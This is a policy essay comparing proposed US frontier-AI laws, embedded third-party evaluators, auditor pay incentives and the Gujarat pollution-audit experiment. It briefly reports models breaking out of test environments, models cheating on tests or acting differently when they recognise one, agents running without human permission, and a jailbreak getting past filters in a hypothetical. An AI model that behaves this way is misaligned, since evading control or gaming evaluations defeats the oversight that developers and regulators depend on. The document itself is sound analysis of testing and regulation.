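The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an IVO to decide whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple expected-value reading, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion. It would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth more than that, as those of a successful commercial model easily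 could be. The definition is lenient because it sets no upper limit on the risk and lets benefits to a company's customers offset danger to people who never used the product. However, an IVO could apply it more strictly, and the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments.

The IVOs would devise most of the testing methods. An applicant for a licence submits a plan with the benchmarks and techniques it proposes to use, and the Under Secretary decides whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete, if the IVO loses its independence from the industry, or if models it verified fall short. In the last case, an IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

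King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue, because detailed technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date. He also expects competition among IVOs to reward good work, and notes that the Under Secretary would receive each six-monthly assessment at the same time as the developer, so the company could not conceal a poor report. But each very large developer would choose its own IVO, and King himself remarks that no developer wants one that is slow or expensive, as a thorough IVO may well be. His argument about outdated standards also applies less strongly to the SAFE model, in which the government could revise its standards without a new act of Congress.

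The IVO cannot stop a release. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

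The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
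3. The developer can ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
4. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and from there to the appeals court for the DC Circuit.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum penalty for breaking the bill's reporting rules. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress.

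The procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export-control law for that purpose, as it may have done with Fable 5, though it could still restrict a model by giving some other reason. To a developer worried about arbitrary treatment, this clause may matter as much as the right to a hearing.

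King identifies two loopholes. First, a well-funded laboratory with no product could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the top tier, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue. With no revenue, it would also escape the middle tier and have to provide only transparency and incident reports. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the bill and its emergency power. King proposes letting either spending or revenue trigger the top tier, allowing the computing threshold to be raised or lowered, and adding benchmark scores as another way for a model to qualify.

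Much of the fight over the bill was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI development. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that clause, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The July bill limited preemption to state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", called the July bill the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Its sponsors defended the remaining preemption in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight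 of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to give developers one national standard. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, admitted the bill was imperfect and argued for something that could pass.

Like SAFE and MONITOR, Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and a federal power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

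### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory but give CAISI no power to block a launch or delay it past a deadline. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company wants federal staff to lead the testing because federal experts have access to classified systems and have resources no state can match. Lehane also thinks states should not make what amount to national security decisions for the whole country.

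Lehane's best argument for a deadline is that delay also harms safety. A model that can find flaws in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who attack it, so he wants trusted defenders to get new models quickly. That is a good reason to test fast, but not to let a company proceed after a completed test has gone badly. Lehane writes that critical decisions should be made by "democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs", yet the blueprint leaves the release decision to the laboratory.

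The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for listing duties that must be carried out in sequence without stating their prerequisites. The tests for severe risks, the audits and a "procurement gate", which sets conditions for selling to the government, all depend on methods that do not exist yet. The deadline makes this problem worse. If CAISI had to invent a test in the time allowed, it would often finish late, and the developer would then be free to release the model.

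Lehane is open to laws other than the blueprint. In his July article, he called the Obernolte-Trahan proposal "a productive step forward" and supported independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection alongside CAISI's tests.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is much more cautious than the company's June framework, which would have let the government itself block a release. Politico published the draft on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing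 its assessment.

The threshold for blocking a model resembles FRONTIER's: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The bills differ more in who decides, because the Commerce Secretary could not issue an order. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

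Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that under the draft the court would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. In practice a judge would hear a lot about the second harm, because the department would have to prove it to win. The more serious objection is that the model may already be in use while the department is proving its case. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

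Other critics focused on the evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Bullock predicted evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with improvements on FRONTIER, including good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

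Anthropic first defended the bill through a spokesperson, who said that it represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company then promised to rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself criticised a proposed ten-year override of state AI rules as "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

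Hashim attributes the draft's caution to how the executive branch treated the company, which seems likely. Officials shut off one of its models based on a tip, so it has obvious reasons to want a judge to check the Commerce Secretary's power. But the same rule would protect every other developer, including one that deserved to be stopped.

### Two weeks before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much the proposals differ. In it, each scheme is fully in force, and a very large developer plans to release a model on day 14. On day 0, testers find that the model can guide a moderately skilled hacker through an attack on the software that runs power stations, including steps that no public source explains. They estimate that a single attack could do $2 billion of damage. The model's filters block most requests for this kind of help, but a known jailbreak gets past them.

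Under SAFE, the government's evaluators are already on site and may have run the test themselves. They can compare the result with the federal standard, ask for better filters and retest the model. If the model fails the standard, the company cannot lawfully deploy it. The Secretary can also block it as unacceptably dangerous. Because the tests cover internal deployment, the company's own engineers might have to stop using the model too. During the 18-month wait, the evaluators would not yet be there, so the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after learning of the finding some other way.

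Under MONITOR, the private verifier reports the result, and the company cannot launch the model until the regulator approves it. The company can repair the filters and submit the model again. The British institute takes one to two weeks to follow up a worrying automated result by hand, so at that pace one round of checks could use up all the time left before launch. The launch date would probably slip even if the repair worked.

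Under the July version of FRONTIER, nobody in government has to test this model before release. The IVO reports every six months, so the finding may come between two reports, but the developer must report catastrophic risks to the Under Secretary. The developer must also explain in its published framework how it decides whether to deploy a model. Ignoring that framework could cost it up to $1 million a day.

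If the IVO learns of the result at once and judges the risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary by day 3. The company may then get a chance to fix the filters. If the company fails and the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 4, the order lasts until day 49, five weeks after the planned launch. A final order starting then would run to day 139. The company could demand a hearing at any point, and the Secretary would have to prove the case.

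If the model instead made possible a hundred separate attacks costing $50 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would reach $1 billion. The Secretary would have no power to act under the July bill unless one of the attacks killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Trahan's revised version would allow a state with a stronger law to act.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI evaluates the model and tells the company what it found. The company decides whether to launch on day 14. If CAISI is still checking the jailbreak when its deadline passes, the company can launch anyway. Officials could try persuasion, refuse to buy the model or use a power outside the plan, such as export control.

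Under Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the evaluator completes its assessment. If the evaluator spends ten days confirming the result, its report can reach the Commerce Department as late as day 13. The department's lawyers then have a day to gather their own evidence and file a petition. Unless the court first granted a temporary order, the company could release the model while the judge was still reading the petition. If the department then won, the court would have to order the company to withdraw a model that people were already using.

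With evidence this clear, most developers would postpone the launch without an order. The choice of scheme matters more when the evidence is doubtful, for example if the model's score partly reflects cheating or if testers disagree about whether a real attacker could repeat the result. Under MONITOR, the company would lose time to what might be a false alarm. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court. Under OpenAI's plan, it would be up to the company to resolve the doubt. SAFE and the July FRONTIER bill would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee the president can dismiss.

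### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a release, and on what ground | Timing and appeal | If nobody acts by launch day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months; sponsors promise "due process" | Company may launch if the model meets the standards |
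| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Private verifiers | Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | No release before a decision; at least the general right to sue an agency | Company must wait |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developer's framework, within federal minimum rules; IVO methods that Commerce approves | Developer tests; licensed IVO assesses its practices | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Referral in 72 hours; orders of 45 and 90 days; hearing, then federal court | Company may launch |
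| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards; stronger state laws survive | Private verifiers | The federal government, if the model is dangerous | At least the general right to sue an agency | Company may launch |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | Energy Department, with third parties | Nobody on the results; the law bars release by a company that refuses to take part | Permanent framework to follow | Company may launch if it has taken part |
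| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI | CAISI | Nobody | Evaluation lapses at a deadline | Company may launch |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Evaluators choose their methods; Commerce may not set standards | Registered private evaluators | Federal court, on a threshold close to FRONTIER's | Report within 72 hours of a completed assessment; court owes Commerce no deference | Company may launch |

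## Private testing and the problem of who pays the tester

Two of the three main bills in Congress would leave testing to private organisations, and under the White House accord six companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. The usual objection to private testing is that a tester that depends on a company has a reason to go easy on it. A tester may depend on a company because the company pays it, chooses it, decides what it can see or limits what it can publish.

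### Testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and pointed to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

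Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. METR publishes its own reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

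Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows. A government tester would have to keep many of the same secrets, so the public would not necessarily see more.

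OpenAI started a similar scheme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.
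- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to redact material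 or delay publication.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke out of test environments, and tests like those often involve unreleased models. If Transluce found a grave fault in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public.

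Apollo negotiated somewhat better protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge and Goodfire's part in it looks like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have refused, which is evidence of its independence, but in other industries few auditors are also possible acquisition targets for the company they assess.

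All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois has made auditing a legal duty with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company subject to such a duty cannot avoid a bad report by skipping the audit, though it may still look for a more agreeable auditor. Congress could cancel the duty before it starts. Hashim lists SB 315 among the state laws that both Anthropic's draft bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override.

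### Testers who take no fee

Several of the best-known evaluators already refuse payment from the companies they test. METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. It also receives some public money, from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that it takes no compensation for its evaluations. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it relies on for its research and engineering as well as its tests. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

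Donations may not cover regular testing of every frontier model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger source of funding. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. That averages $200 million a year from each, about 13 times CAISI's $15 million budget. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but it concedes that there is not yet a settled system for funding independent evaluation.

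| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies access and equipment | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce bears its own staff costs; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
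| Accenture at Anthropic | Both companies invest in capacity | Anthropic, by agreement with Accenture | Accenture, with weaker rights than METR's |
| METR's tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's released models | METR's donors | METR | METR alone |

Refusing fees seems to help a tester speak freely. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown the model's limits. A tester that wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed the conclusion without criticizing the reasoning.

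METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the same months, is less reassuring. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR let each company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its information. It contested few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. METR said it made these choices because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and is unusually frank about the process. No fee was involved, so the pressure must have had another source, such as a company's ability to deny a tester access to its next model if it dislikes a report.

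Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

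The point about authority is the most persuasive. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are a weaker argument for public testing, because the field is small and many of the skilled testers a government recruited would have the same ties.

### What a repeat fee does to an auditor

If private testing expands, most auditors will probably charge the developers whose models they test, which can discourage them from reporting flaws. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the client is worth $5 million. The auditor then finds a serious flaw in the developer's new model. If reporting it carries a 60% chance of losing the client, the expected cost of reporting is 60% of $5 million, or $3 million.

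The auditor could instead pass the model and hope that nobody finds out. Suppose discovery would ruin its business, which is worth $40 million because it has other clients. A false pass then makes financial sense if the chance of discovery is below $3 million divided by $40 million, or 7.5%. For a small auditor with no other clients, whose business is worth only $5 million, a false pass makes financial sense if the chance is below 60%.

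| Auditor | Expected cost of an honest "fail" | Loss if someone discovers a false "pass" | A false pass pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, chosen and paid by the developer | $3 million | $40 million | below 7.5% |
| One client, chosen and paid by the developer | $3 million | $5 million | below 60% |
| Large, assigned by a third party for a fixed fee | $0 | $40 million | never above zero |

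The table doesn't include the size of the disaster the flaw might cause. Whether a bad model does $50 million or $50 billion of damage, the auditor can lose only its own business, unless the law makes it pay more and it has insurance to cover the bill. Because there are only about five frontier developers, many specialist auditors will also be closer to the one-client case than to the large one.

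Independent repeat tests would raise the chance of discovery. If another team repeated one audit in five and caught the flaw four times out of five, that chance would be at least 16%, enough to keep the large auditor honest but not the small one. This calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which restrain many people. It also ignores that an auditor can help a client without lying, by settling a series of doubtful points in the client's favour.

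### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They describe the experiment as a response to a conflict of interest found in many markets, where the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

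Gujarat had turned to private auditors because public inspection seemed to be failing. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

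In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, so auditors must have been making some readings up. The regulator barely used the reports.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers chose half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

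1. The scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, that covered the cost of proper measurement and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
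4. In the second year, auditors learned that their pay would depend on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the same agencies repeat readings at these factories too, so they could compare reported pollution with true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as legal. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Under the new system, their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap.

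The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and they had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that could not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, and the experiment does not show what central payment would achieve alone. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, though it does not come from random assignment.

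The lesson is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, a pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, but if two honest teams test a frontier model, one may get dangerous help out of it and the other may not, simply because one team is more skilled. A mismatch between their results would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than it was in Gujarat. Second, Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, so an accurate report had consequences. If nobody can stop a model's release, honest auditors might change little.

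Back-checks should be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could test the same version months later with the same tools and read the complete transcripts of the original test.

### When the state should do a job itself

In Gujarat, private auditors became more honest without becoming public employees. The state could go further and employ the testers itself. Economists have long asked when a government should provide a service itself rather than contract it out, and the standard treatment is *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). The paper starts from the fact that no contract can specify everything that matters about a service, so a private provider may meet every term and still save money in ways that make the service worse. Its main example is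 prisons, where a contractor might hire cheaper, less capable guards and end up with more violence.

In the model, the person running the service can put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c(e)* but does damage *b(e)* to quality that the contract does not cover. Effort *i* goes into improvements worth *β(i)*. Society would want to maximise the total of all these gains and losses, but neither kind of provider receives that total:

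- Society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i
- Private contractor: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i
- Public employee: ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without permission, keep all the savings and ignore the damage. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements. The government can also replace the employee and keep using some of their ideas. The share of the gain that would be lost without the employee is λ, a number between 0 and 1.

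The contractor therefore cuts costs too much. It also invests too little in innovation, though more than the public employee, who gains even less from it. So public provision is better if cost-cutting does great harm and innovation matters little, or if public employees have nearly as much reason to innovate as contractors do.

As an invented example, suppose that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 8√i and λ = ½, with amounts in millions of dollars, and that every dollar saved destroys more than a dollar's worth of quality. The contractor puts $4 million of effort into cost-cutting, which saves $8 million, and another $4 million into improvements worth $16 million. Its net contribution is $16 million before the damage to quality. The government refuses its employee's cost cuts because they would do more harm than good. The employee puts $1 million of effort into improvements worth $8 million, for a net contribution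 of $7 million. The state should therefore do the job itself if the contractor's cuts do more than $9 million of damage, or about $1.13 for every dollar saved.

Testing AI models looks at first like a strong case for public provision. A contract can require an evaluator to check whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it can't easily specify how hard to try. An evaluator that skips a week of expert probing may produce a report that looks just as thorough. Suppose it skips a $100,000 study that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million, or $10 for every dollar saved, far above the break-even point of $1.13.

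But innovation is also unusually important in this field. Models cheat on tests, and some behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators have to keep inventing better methods. If improvements in the example were four times as valuable, the break-even point would rise from $1.13 to $10.50 for every dollar saved. The private evaluator that skipped the study would then be the better choice, but only very slightly. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI testing, and a small change in either would reverse the result.

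In the later paper *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer argues that competition, reputation and the possibility of nonprofit providers all strengthen the case for private provision. He also cites political patronage and corruption as reasons to be wary of public provision. The point about nonprofits fits METR and Transluce well, since no owner keeps the money they save.

In another respect, the model is too favorable to private testing, because it assumes that the government buys the service and wants it done well. A government that pays for a private prison, for example, has a reason to object if the prison neglects its inmates. In AI testing, the buyer is usually the developer, which may be happy with a less thorough test.

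### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of private testing know about this problem, and most want the state to supervise the testers. Brundage and colleagues propose that the "auditor of auditors" oversee a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, so that companies stop "grading their own homework".

They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors could rule out any significant deception. They recommend starting with the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and having the leading companies move soon to the second, which involves deeper access and less reliance on company statements. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. Embedded evaluators like METR's at Anthropic seem to be a step toward the second level.

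They also list protections for auditors' independence. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. An audit should lapse when the system has changed enough to undermine the audit's findings. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report even if the public gets a redacted one.

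Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could expect business from such a regime, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so its treatment of payment deserves a close look. The paper says people should "urgently" explore alternatives to having the audited company pay, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which it uses as a model, did not abolish that practice. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress created the board in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

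Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes independent verification organizations. Its proposal builds on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in 2019. In that model, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private verifiers to work out how to achieve and check it. Developers choose among the verifiers, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. In 2025 Fathom supported a California bill, SB 813, that offered developers some protection in lawsuits if they earned certification.

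The best reason for having several verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well. Competing teams will try different methods, and one may notice a danger that another misses. A single government laboratory that overlooked a type of danger would overlook it in every model in the country. With private verifiers, the government would also need fewer specialists, since it would judge a handful of verifiers instead of running every test.

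But competition rewards testers for giving customers what they want, and here the customer is the developer. Charlie Bullock therefore warns that Anthropic's draft bill, which has no licensing for evaluators, would produce cheap and lenient audits.

Licensing may not be enough, judging by Gujarat's experience. Auditors there needed certification and could lose it for false reports, yet the price of an audit still fell below the cost of doing one. The threat of losing a licence had little effect because nobody was checking the readings. Under the FRONTIER bill, the government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short. But the disasters the bill is meant to prevent are rare, so without repeat tests a lax verifier might go undetected for years.

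Supporters can answer that a verifier's reputation is worth more to it than any one contract. Credit rating agencies also depend on their reputations, but their record is not encouraging. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

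### Central payment and random assignment

Under a reform on the Gujarat model, private organisations would still do the testing, but developers would no longer choose their testers. Each frontier developer would pay a levy into a common fund. A public body would draw the tester by lot from the licensed organisations with the right skills and pay it a fixed fee. Another team would repeat a sample of the tests. In the invented calculation above, the auditor would then lose no money by honestly reporting a "fail", so even a small risk of discovery would deter a false pass.

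None of the main proposals goes this far. Under the July FRONTIER bill, for instance, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier. An amendment requiring random assignment would be simple to write, though developers might object to opening their secrets to an organisation they had not picked. Letting them reject a tester for a specific security reason would meet most of that objection. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for security reasons.

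The small number of capable testers is a greater difficulty. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, each is likely to test the same developer again soon, even if a lottery assigns the work. Testers may also want other business from the developer. A consultancy that runs a strict test for a fixed fee could lose a much larger contract to help the developer's customers. The law would have to bar testers from selling other services to the companies they might test, which would exclude some of the firms best able to expand quickly. Individual testers, whether private or government, may hope for a job at the developer, and only a waiting period before they could take one would deal with that.

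Central payment would also do little to reduce testers' dependence on developers for access. METR softened its report on four companies even though it had taken no fee from them. It needed their cooperation, and would have needed it just as much with public funding. Only a legal right to access the models until the work is finished would remove that pressure. Congress could give this right to private testers as easily as to civil servants. The right would have to come with rules on publication, because a developer that could no longer exclude a critical tester would have more reason to fight over redactions.

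A few public employees would still have to run the lottery, set the fee, commission the repeat tests and punish testers who cheat. Companies that finance the fund will lobby to keep the levy low, and too small a fee would bring back the cheap audits of Gujarat. But this organisation would be much smaller than a national testing laboratory, and a supervised nonprofit could do part of the work.

The financial conflict of interest is therefore a weaker argument for government testers than it first appears. Central payment, random assignment and back-checks would probably remove most of it, if testers also had a legal right of access. The reform is least convincing when two competent teams disagree about what a model can do. The supervisors would have to decide whether the original tester had been careless, favoured the developer or simply faced a hard problem, and they would need people who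 can test a frontier model themselves to do that.

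## Whether government staff can do the testing

Even a mostly private testing system needs some skilled public employees to supervise it, and doing all the testing in government would take many more. The British and American institutes are the same age, but the British one now has far more money and staff.

### What CAISI has to work with

CAISI's budget was $15 million a year in August and is probably $10 million now. Sexton took the August figure from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which counted both the appropriation of up to $10 million that Congress made for the 2026 fiscal year and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan was spread over 2025 and 2026, so it added about $5 million a year. The fiscal year and the loan period both ended on September 30. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November,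 puts the budget at $10 million a year.

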